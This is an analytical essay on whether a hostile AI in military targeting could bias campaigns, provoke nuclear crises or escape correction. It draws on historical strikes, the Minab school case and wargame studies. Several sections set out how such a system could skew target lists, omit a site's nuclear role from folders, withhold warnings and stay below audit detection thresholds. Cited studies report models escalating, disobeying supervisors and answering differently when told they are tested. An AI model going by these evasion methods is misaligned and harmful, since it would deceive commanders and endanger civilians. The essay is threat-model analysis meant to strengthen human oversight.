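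Johnston and Jordan disagree less than they seem to. Johnston says removing a leader is "not a silver bullet" and works better as part of a wider campaign, while Jordan accepts that it sometimes succeeds. Good Authority, a political science site, found little consensus among researchers. For a hostile AI, this disagreement means that putting a leader on a target list could matter far more than putting a fuel depot on it, but the effect would be hard to predict.

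The White House count that Klare cites for the 2026 war with Iran does not separate people from headquarters or communications sites among its command-and-control targets, and it doesn't measure whether attacks on the leadership achieved their political aim. Jones and Olken, and separately Johnston, rely on comparing successful attempts with failed ones, which a single war does not allow. Less than a year has also passed since the first strikes.

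### A tenth of the strikes

Redirecting a small share of the strikes in a large campaign can greatly change one part of it. In the same White House count, 1,450 of the 13,000 targets were industrial. If a system had shifted a tenth of all targets (1,300, or about 34 a day) from other categories to industry, the industrial total would have risen by 90%, to 2,750. If it had shifted 1,300 away from industry, only 150 industrial targets would have remained. In general, moving a fraction *f* of *N* strikes into or out of a category of size *C* changes that category by *f* × *N* / *C* relative to its original size.

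Random errors would change a campaign much less than a consistent bias would. Suppose each of 13,000 choices had an error equally likely to add or remove one strike on industry. Most of these errors would cancel out, and the typical imbalance would be the square root of 13,000, or about 114 strikes. A system that pushed one choice in ten, always in the same direction, would produce an imbalance of 1,300 strikes, more than 11 times as large.

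Even so, 1,300 redirected strikes would do less than 1,300 strikes' worth of extra damage. Suppose commanders would have hit a quarter of these targets later anyway, leaving 975. If Iran made up half of the lost output from stocks, repairs or other factories, the effect would be equivalent to about 488 strikes. If a fifth of those were unnecessary because the factories had already stopped for lack of electricity, about 390 would remain. These fractions are invented, but they show how the effect could be 70% smaller than the number of redirected strikes implies. The remaining 390 would still equal more than a quarter of the original industrial category.

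Repair time can matter more than the number of strikes. If a force hits *r* targets a day and each takes *d* days to repair, the number out of action at any time settles at about *r* × *d*. At 34 strikes a day, a campaign against railway lines that crews can repair overnight would keep about 34 of them closed. The same number of strikes against plants that take a month to repair would eventually keep about 1,000 out of action. Spaatz made essentially this argument for oil. A system could therefore weaken a campaign while choosing only valid targets, by preferring those the enemy could repair quickly.

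Faster targeting partly offsets an enemy's repairs. Klare reports that US officials value Maven's speed because it lets forces keep striking Iranian capabilities before Iran can rebuild them. But a commander who also relies on the system to decide what to strike again gives it more influence over which repairs succeed.

A commander would have less reason to notice a hostile system diverting its 1,300 strikes if it took them from parts of the campaign where they would have achieved little, because the campaign would lose almost nothing there. The US nuclear target list had room for hundreds of unnecessary weapons, and a conventional force that hits hundreds of targets a day could have a similar surplus. A force short of missiles would lose more from each diverted strike.

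### Spoiling a campaign and steering one

Making a campaign go worse requires much less foresight than steering it to a chosen result. In Vietnam, bombing hamlets because of how their scores were rounded strengthened the insurgency and weakened local government, the opposite of what planners intended. To make the United States do badly, a hostile system could have graded contested hamlets slightly too low, which would have led to more bombing, more insecurity and then still more bombing. Poor results might not have exposed the system. Dell and Querubin write that when firepower failed to end the war as quickly as expected, military leaders argued that they had not used enough of it.

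To steer a campaign, a system would have to predict the effect of each strike, and even the direction of that effect can differ between wars. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall, who found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled. A system trained on evidence from Vietnam would have predicted that attacks would rise in those villages.

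Physical effects can be hard to predict too. In the spring of 1944, Zuckerman estimated that it would take 1,200 tons of bombs to put a bridge over the Seine out of use. The economists thought less than a third of that would be enough. In a test on 7 May, six fighter-bombers brought down the bridge at Vernon with about six tons. Rostow admits that the result owed a lot to luck, and to pilots who had practised on bridges in Texas. But a photograph of the wreck was on every general's desk the next morning, and Tedder gave way, so this one success determined where many more bombs would fall.

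Political results usually depend on several people reacting in turn. Suppose a plan needs four such reactions, and a system can predict each one correctly 70% of the time. If it had to fix the whole plan in advance, it would succeed 24% of the time (0.7⁴). It could do better by revising its recommendations after each reaction, much as the Vietnam grades changed every quarter. But it would have to wait for the reactions, and the people it was trying to influence would also be responding to elections, allies and events that a target list can't control. A system that predicted much better than humans would have better odds, but none of the evidence from Vietnam, the Second World War or the killing of leaders shows anyone reliably steering a war to a chosen political result by choosing targets.

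An AI would gain little power merely by spoiling a military campaign. The enemy would be the first to benefit, and it might have no reason to give the AI anything. Spoiling the campaign could still help the AI by weakening a government that would otherwise have stopped it, though the AI would need some other way to exploit that weakness. It could also help by prolonging a war in which the armed force came to depend more on the AI, but commanders would have to respond to poor results by giving the system more authority instead of replacing it.

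## Whether a target choice can cause escalation or split an alliance

A slightly biased list changes a campaign only over thousands of strikes, but a single strike could change a war overnight if it made a nuclear-armed government fear that it was about to lose its nuclear weapons. So could a strike that killed citizens of a country outside the war, or a leader whose government would feel bound to retaliate.

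### How ordinary fighting can threaten nuclear forces

*Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992), a study of the military competition in Europe in the 1980s, argued that conventional fighting could create pressure to use nuclear weapons even if nobody wanted a nuclear war or made a careless mistake. For example, NATO pilots would have tried to destroy Soviet air defence radars to reach targets on the ground, but Moscow also relied on radars to warn it of nuclear bombers. Western navies hunting Soviet submarines might also have sunk some that carried nuclear missiles.

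The risk has since spread to satellites and computer networks. A Carnegie Endowment report, written with Russian and Chinese researchers, uses "entanglement" for several ways in which nuclear and conventional forces become mixed. Some missiles can carry either kind of warhead, some bases house both kinds of force, and conventional weapons can threaten nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) concentrates on command, communication and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) explains that the United States relies on more of these systems than it once did, and has fewer backups, because it cut costs after the Cold War. China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack such systems in a conventional war.

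US warning satellites are an example. They would detect nuclear missiles heading for the United States, but they also detect conventional missiles aimed at Europe, which gives missile defence crews time to prepare. Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles past those defences. Acton points out in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that the attack would look to Washington like preparation for nuclear war.

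*Escalation through Entanglement* names two ways such an attack could lead to escalation. In "misinterpreted warning", a government takes a strike made for conventional reasons as a sign that a nuclear attack is coming. In the "damage-limitation window", a government fears it will soon lose the ability to find and intercept enemy missiles, so it feels pressure to act while it still can. A third, older danger is crisis instability, in which a government fears losing its nuclear weapons unless it uses them first.

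In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) applied similar reasoning to a conventional war between China and the United States. Such a war could threaten China's ability to retaliate, and Chinese leaders might be especially pessimistic about that threat. They could reasonably fear that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. Talmadge thinks they might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, despite China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

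In a later essay, reposted as Al Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, Talmadge called this risk "not high in absolute terms". Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded US forces in the Pacific, had estimated the odds of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China at "somewhere between nil and zero". In his reply to Talmadge, Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he objected that she ignored how high the threshold for nuclear use would be in such a conflict. He also thought she wrongly assumed that the United States would begin with a full-scale air and missile assault. Their disagreement is therefore partly about targets, since a smaller campaign would threaten fewer of the sites she worries about.

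### From a command centre to fear of a disarming attack

Suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war, and a Chinese command centre is directing missiles at US ships. A targeting system uses intercepted signals to locate the centre and ranks it near the top of the target list, because destroying it would protect the fleet. Analysts confirm that it is a military site, a lawyer finds few civilians nearby, and the commander approves the strike.

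The centre also passes orders to a nuclear missile brigade. After the strike, Beijing can't reach some of its launchers and doesn't know whether the United States meant to cut them off. The Pentagon acknowledged this danger in its 2019 annual report on China's military, which warned that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could create nuclear "use-or-lose pressures" (Defense News, *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*).

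Suppose that before the strike, Chinese leaders had thought there was a 2% chance that the United States was preparing to destroy their nuclear forces. Suppose also that they would expect a 90% chance of a strike on the command centre if it were, and a 30% chance in a purely conventional war. The strike is three times as likely in the first case, so it should triple the odds they give to a disarming attack, from 2:98 to 6:98, which is a probability of about 6%.

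US aircraft then hit a warning radar and a satellite ground station. If each strike triples the odds again, they reach 54:98, or about 36%. In general, if *p* is the initial probability and each of *n* strikes is *k* times as likely before a disarming attack as in a conventional war, the new odds are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *k*ⁿ.

These numbers are invented, and the formula treats each strike as independent evidence. A conventional campaign that hits one such site will probably hit others, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, an approver could examine all three sites, find each a useful and lawful target, and miss how Beijing would interpret the strikes together.

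Chinese leaders could respond by moving their missile launchers out of their bases, raising the alert level or issuing a threat. US officials might see those steps as preparations for an attack, even if China fired nothing. Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an incoming nuclear attack, before they could be destroyed. Such a policy would make losing a warning radar more frightening.

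Staff could interrupt this sequence by putting the command centre on the restricted target list, so that only a senior official could approve a strike. Acton's simplest proposal is to make officers more aware of the danger, with one senior official responsible for doing so. Both safeguards require someone to know that the site also serves nuclear forces. A hostile AI could leave that fact out of the folder while describing the site's conventional role accurately.

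Even an AI with no hostile aims might recommend the strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision support systems may keep recommending actions that escalate a conflict because they optimise for tactical gains and give too little weight to political consequences. The command centre would score highly on almost any measure of tactical value.

### Strikes on Russia's radars and bombers

Ukraine tested part of this theory in May 2024, when its drones damaged a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that watches for nuclear missiles. A few days later they targeted another near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. US officials told *The Washington Post* that they had raised concerns with Kyiv because they believed the radars were not supporting Russia's war. A Ukrainian official said the aim was to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian military activity. The two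 governments therefore disagreed about whether the radars had any conventional role.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine went further and attacked Russia's long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. It had smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near several airbases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around half of those.

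Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear policy had allowed it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on critical sites threatened its ability to retaliate. Russia did not use them after either operation. This is evidence against the view that any strike on a nuclear force leads quickly to nuclear war, but Russia had reasons for restraint that China might lack in a war with the United States. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear attack from it, and tripling a probability close to zero, as in the calculation above, leaves it close to zero. Russia also still had other radars, missiles in silos and submarines at sea.

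Two operations are also too few to rule out a risk that governments would consider enormous. If each had carried a 5% risk of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 90% chance that neither led to it.

### The embassy in Belgrade

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo. The CIA nominated the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency as a target. CIA officers had only a street address, so they estimated the location from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets and chose the wrong building. On the night of 7 May, a US B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy with satellite-guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people.

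George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that July that this was the only strike of the campaign that his agency had organised and directed. The embassy had moved to that site in 1996, and American diplomats had visited it there. But the databases that officers used to check targets still gave its old address, so the reviewers compared one error with another and found no conflict. (Out-of-date maps may also have contributed to the Minab strike in 2026.)

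One intelligence officer suspected that the procurement agency was in a different building and raised this with colleagues in Europe before the strike, but they did not take the target off the list. He did not know that the building was an embassy. The diplomats who had been inside could have identified it if anyone had shown them the target.

Crowds in Beijing besieged the US embassy for several days, and protesters set fire to the American consul's residence in Chengdu. China suspended military exchanges and talks on arms control and human rights. Many Chinese officials did not believe the bombing was an accident. NATO largely stopped bombing targets in Belgrade for about two weeks.

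The worst of the crisis passed within months, though the mistrust lasted much longer. President Clinton apologised, and the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and later $28 million for the building. In June China could have vetoed the UN resolution that followed the end of the war, but it abstained. It reached a trade agreement with Washington in November, and military exchanges resumed early in 2000.

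NATO did not split over the strike. A few days later the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had to apologise for it in Beijing, though German forces had not carried it out. The allies still kept fighting until Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw. A hostile AI trying to break up an alliance would need more than one embarrassing error. It might do better by repeatedly proposing strikes on targets that one member had strong reasons to protect, such as factories owned by its companies. But that member's representatives could object each time, and after several such strikes they would probably ask who kept proposing them.

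### The shelter at Al Firdos

During the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, US planners identified a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad, which they called Al Firdos, as a command post. It had a camouflaged roof and a military-style fence, and analysts had detected military communications there. They also knew it had been built as an air raid shelter. Early on 13 February, two F-117 aircraft each dropped a bomb on it. Hundreds of civilians were sleeping inside, and more than 400 died, according to the usual Iraqi count.

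Television pictures of the dead reached the United States the same day. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, began to review targets in Baghdad themselves. Air planners, who had been choosing these targets with little interference, now had to justify each one. They struck only a few in central Baghdad before the war ended on 28 February.

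Here the choice of one target led to dozens of others being taken off the list. The sceptic's argument about substitution therefore fails, because planners who were barred from striking one ministry in central Baghdad could not switch to the one next door. But the restrictions lasted only 15 days and probably made little difference to the outcome of the war. By mid-February the coalition was concentrating on the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait, and it won the ground war in 100 hours.

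The planners could have prevented the deaths if they had learned that families slept in the bunker, and they might have learned this by watching the entrance in the evening. Middle East Watch, a human rights group, later criticised the United States for failing to warn civilians that it no longer regarded the building as a shelter. Nobody vetoed the strike, because the people who could have done so believed the description they were given. A hostile AI could exploit the same weakness by reporting the signals from a building but not the people inside. But Powell and Schwarzkopf responded to the disaster by taking power back from those who chose the targets, so an AI that caused a similar disaster might lose much of its influence.

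### Soleimani on the menu

On 27 December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. US officials blamed a militia backed by Iran and gave President Trump a range of responses. According to *The New York Times*, the most extreme was to kill Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's operations abroad. Military officials reportedly did not expect Trump to choose it. The newspaper said the Pentagon had often offered presidents unlikely options to make the others seem more acceptable.

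Trump first chose air strikes on the militia. After its supporters attacked the US embassy in Baghdad on 31 December, he chose to kill Soleimani, which reportedly stunned some of the officials who had offered the option. A drone strike killed Soleimani and an Iraqi militia leader, Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, near Baghdad airport on 3 January 2020.

Two days later Iraq's parliament passed a non-binding resolution to expel foreign troops, and Iran announced that it would no longer observe the 2015 nuclear deal's limits on uranium enrichment. On 8 January Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It had given Iraq some warning, and nobody at the bases died, though more than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries. A few hours later Iranian air defence crews, expecting a US counterattack, shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people on board.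 Trump did not order further strikes.

The exchange of fire was over in five days, but some of the effects lasted longer. Iran had begun to exceed the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, and the killing made it harder for Iran and the United States to return to the deal. The strike also badly strained relations between the United States and Iraq, its partner against Islamic State. US forces stayed in Iraq, however, so the partnership survived even though the United States had struck Iraq's capital without its consent.

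Trump could have stopped the killing of Soleimani at any time until the drone fired. His advisers could have left it off the list of options they gave him, but it is unclear how much difference that would have made. NBC News reported that he had conditionally authorised the killing seven months earlier, in case Iranian aggression led to an American death. Earlier administrations had also considered killing Soleimani and decided against it. Listing an option can matter a great deal when a leader is angry and short of time, but the leader still makes the choice. To steer his choice, an AI that drafted the list would have had to know how Trump would react to events that had not yet happened.

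### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play governments to see whether they escalate conflicts. An influential early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), used five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each game, one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios.

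Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21% of the actions taken by the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7% of those taken by GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training. Every model escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern that would have predicted the sudden escalations.

Users can reduce this tendency. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with a small model from the company Mistral. When they told it, in fewer than 50 words, to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. However, they tested only one model, and it had no hidden aims, whereas a hostile system could ignore the instruction.

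Better reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Some disobeyed their supervisors and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found much higher rates of nuclear use. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear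 attack, meaning one on the other's homeland.

Each model took a side 14 times, including the games it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. It was much more restrained without a deadline, using tactical weapons in 17% of those games, compared with every game that had a deadline. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions, ranging from a small one to complete surrender.

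By contrast, nuclear use was rare in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by a Washington research institute and Scale AI. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In questions about a crisis, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose to threaten their use 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

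The two results differ partly because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹), which is half of Payne's 95%. The other half may be due to the conditions of his games. Players faced an opponent who fought back, remembered past betrayals and could win outright, and some scenarios told them that an opportunity might not come again. A model's nuclear restraint in a single answer is therefore weak evidence of how it would act in a long crisis.

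A model's advice can also change when the same question is repeated or when it advises a different country. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option only some of the time. On average, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy.

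Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. Half the questions included an extra sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. The added sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7 on a 100-point scale. It also changed which factor most influenced the models' answers, from the likelihood of success for 17 models without the sentence to civilian deaths for 12 models with it. A government that openly tested a model for aggression could therefore get a misleadingly peaceful result, even if the model had no plan to deceive it.

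### Playing a president and ranking targets

None of this evidence directly measures what a model would do with a target list. A model playing a president is given options that explicitly include peace and war, whereas one ranking targets is given a radar, a bridge and a command centre, each with an estimated military value. A model that refuses every request for a nuclear threat could therefore still rank the command centre first, even if the centre is dual-use.

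The simulations could also exaggerate the danger. In Payne's games a model's choice took effect immediately, whereas a validation board and a commander have to approve a target recommendation. The target list contains only conventional strikes, so an AI that wanted nuclear war would have to provoke someone else into starting it. A high rate of nuclear use in a game therefore can't be used to estimate how often a targeting system would cause a nuclear crisis.

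In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play countries in 90 simulated crises and recorded what they chose to strike. All three targeted civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per game and Gemini 0.90. The expected number of civilian casualties per strike also rose, from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These models are now old, and each acted as both leader and targeting officer. But the increase is relevant to any system that keeps recommending targets as a conflict gets worse, because whoever approves the targets may not notice a gradual rise in expected civilian casualties.

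The two roles may not stay separate. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents based on language models are well suited to combining intelligence and managing a battle. Such an agent can look for more sources when two reports conflict, and change how it combines sources to suit the mission. If the same agent helped to plan the campaign, it could choose both the aim that made the command centre important and the evidence about what the centre did.

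### Causing a crisis and directing one

Payne's models were often good at predicting each other, but they failed at some of the most important moments. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. In one of the losses, Claude was close to victory on the second-last turn and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted a lesser move. Accidents, which the victim could not tell from deliberate attacks, occurred in 86% of games. After one player took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

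Human officials have also made wrong predictions in some real cases. Those who offered Trump the option of killing Soleimani misjudged their own president, even though they could meet and question him. A targeting system would have the harder task of predicting the actions of a foreign government that was hiding its intentions and might be getting conflicting advice from its own AI systems.

Causing a crisis takes less foresight. A hostile AI could use the published work on entanglement to find sites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and rank them highly. It would not need to know whether Beijing would respond with a speech, a missile launch or an offer of talks. Suppose each such strike had a 5% chance of causing a major crisis. Twenty strikes would then have about a 64% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only one crisis in ten took the form the AI wanted, the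 chance that the strikes caused a crisis and the first one took that form would be about 6%. Even that crisis might not bring the AI any power. The AI might not get a second attempt, since commanders could start choosing the most sensitive targets themselves, as Powell and Schwarzkopf did.

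## Whether the influence can be noticed and taken back

Powell and Schwarzkopf took control of the targets in Baghdad within days because television had shown them what their bombs had done. The sceptic's fifth premise, that people can correct an AI system or switch it off, assumes that people would discover a hostile system's influence in time to take back control.

The premise also depends on what people would need to reverse. They can't reverse the deaths in a strike. They can partly reverse the course of a campaign, for example by sending aircraft back to the bridges after a week of bombing power stations, although the enemy may have changed how it fights by then. The AI's position in the armed force is reversible if officers can stop relying on the system before it gains anything it could keep. The sceptic's argument needs this last kind of reversibility. A system could become impossible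 to remove from its position even if it had never caused a wrongful death.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude, and the next day US forces hit a school. These events give some evidence about whether people can notice an AI's influence over target lists and whether they can remove it.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated them, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that satellite images also showed separate entrances,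 a playground and sports markings years before the war.

A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but it wasn't linked to the database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, says the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years late.

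In the weeks before the war, planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, so reviewers had far more to check. Officers at Central Command then worked out the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding reported by *The New York Times* and relayed by Futurism. The images they used were seven years old. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also asked the intelligence agencies for the optional vetting that doctrine allows. One former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

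The missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m. Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to at least 175. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the lower figure to a UN mission, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the higher one. Livingstone gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), an article in a partisan newsletter that relays a Bloomberg investigation.

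The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that a related review of the intelligence had been delayed. On 24 July Senator Tim Kaine (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with seven questions and asked for answers by 14 August. Three were about the release of the Pentagon's report and who still had to approve it, and one was about the criteria for judging it. In the other three, Kaine asked how analysts can report a concern about a target, how staff review the target afterwards, and why the school stayed on the list for years after an analyst had raised doubts. The Pentagon had still not published its report by late October.

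### How far AI was to blame

In March, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base was a deliberate target, whereas the armed forces mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. He thought an AI system would have been less likely to make the mistake because it could have compared old and new images or searched the internet. Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. Officials also told *The New York Times* that the strike was human error, whatever the inquiry concluded about software.

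Bloomberg's September account described a larger role for AI. Chennamkulath reports that officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that investigators had found outdated intelligence, a misclassified site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

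These accounts are mostly compatible. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. Maven could then have passed the error on as a recommendation, and automation bias could have led hurried reviewers to accept it. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on automation bias because its sources had worked on the inquiry, while Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike. But the later articles that blame AI all draw on Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't corroborate it. Erfan's headline also goes further than his article, which lists old intelligence, old images and staffing cuts alongside AI.

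None of these accounts suggests that an AI system wanted the school destroyed. The case still helps in judging what a hostile system could do, because a false description of the building passed every check for years. A hostile system could have ranked the site highly and relied on everyone else to trust the old entry, without having to invent the naval base itself.

### Noticing a wrong entry

An analyst had noted the problem about seven years before the strike, but the note was not transferred from one database to another. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system to try to prevent such failures, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge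 whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more publicly available information and update the evidence more thoroughly before a strike.

These changes would probably have saved the school if the system was honest, since even a simple search could have raised a doubt. But they could make matters worse with a hostile system, because reviewers who come to expect warnings about doubtful entries may take the absence of a warning as evidence that an entry is sound. The armed forces still prevent Maven from altering the authoritative database, so a hostile system could withhold a warning but couldn't use Maven to rewrite the record that people would check its output against.

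Officials knew within hours of the strike that US forces were responsible, according to people involved in the inquiry cited in PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but the claim fits the other reporting. Public acknowledgement came much more slowly. Trump blamed Iran, and the head of Central Command later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. A detailed account of the causes took almost seven months to reach the press.

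This mistaken strike was among the easiest to notice, because it killed children at a named school and drew journalists, human rights groups and a UN mission. A missile that hits an empty warehouse by mistake attracts none of them. Outsiders also seldom know whether AI was involved in a particular strike. In February 2024 US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the Iraqi government said that civilian sites were among them. Central Command's chief technology officer disclosed that month that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual US strikes. Without such disclosures, nobody outside the armed forces can compare errors in AI-recommended strikes with errors in other strikes.

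### What an audit would need

One bad strike cannot show whether a system is pushing a campaign in some direction, because honest systems make mistakes too. An auditor would have to compare error rates. Suppose 10% of a system's recommendations are usually wrong, the rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender, and the auditor wants to know whether the rate has risen to 15%. The auditor reviews a random group of earlier strikes and a random group of recent ones. If *p*₁ is the old error rate and *p*₂ the new one, the number of strikes needed in each group is roughly

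*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). For a rise from 10% to 15%, the result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 strikes in each group and 1,360 in all. With 300 in each group, the auditor would miss the rise more than half the time.

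Smaller changes are much harder to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number. The last column below applies each rise to a campaign against 13,000 targets, the White House's count for the first 38 days of the Iran war.

| Rise in error rate | Strikes to review in each group | Extra wrong strikes in 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | about 200 | 1,300 |
| 10% to 15% | about 680 | 650 |
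| 10% to 12% | about 3,800 | 260 |
| 10% to 11% | about 14,700 | 130 |

This method could hardly detect a hostile system that added 130 wrong strikes, because to do so each group would have to be larger than the whole campaign. A single deliberate strike would be even harder to find. If the auditor sampled 680 of the 13,000 strikes, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including it.

Auditors could do better if they knew which strikes to check. If errors had risen from 10% to 50% among strikes on sites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, fewer than 30 strikes in each group would probably be enough to show the increase. But an audit of errors would miss a system that chose only valid targets, so auditors would also have to compare the mix of targets with the commander's guidance and with a list that someone else had prepared.

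The calculation also needs a reliable baseline, which outsiders don't have. The best-known public figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. In Pentagon data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old, and they measure how well software recognised objects in images. They don't measure how many strikes hit the wrong thing, because people and other sources of intelligence also help determine what is struck.

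### Who does the checking

The auditor's figure of 680 strikes per group assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong strike they examine. If they recognise only half, a true rise in the rate of wrong strikes from 10% to 15% looks like a rise from 5% to 7.5%, and the number of strikes needed in each group more than doubles, to about 1,470. If the reviewers judged each strike only from the file that the system had prepared, they might recognise none of the errors it was trying to hide, in which case a larger sample would not help.

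The sceptic's fifth premise therefore depends on independent damage assessment. Someone has to check what a missile hit, using sources that the AI recommending targets does not control, such as new satellite images examined by a separate team, intercepted messages, or local hospitals and journalists. Letting the AI assess the damage from its own recommendations would remove much of this protection.

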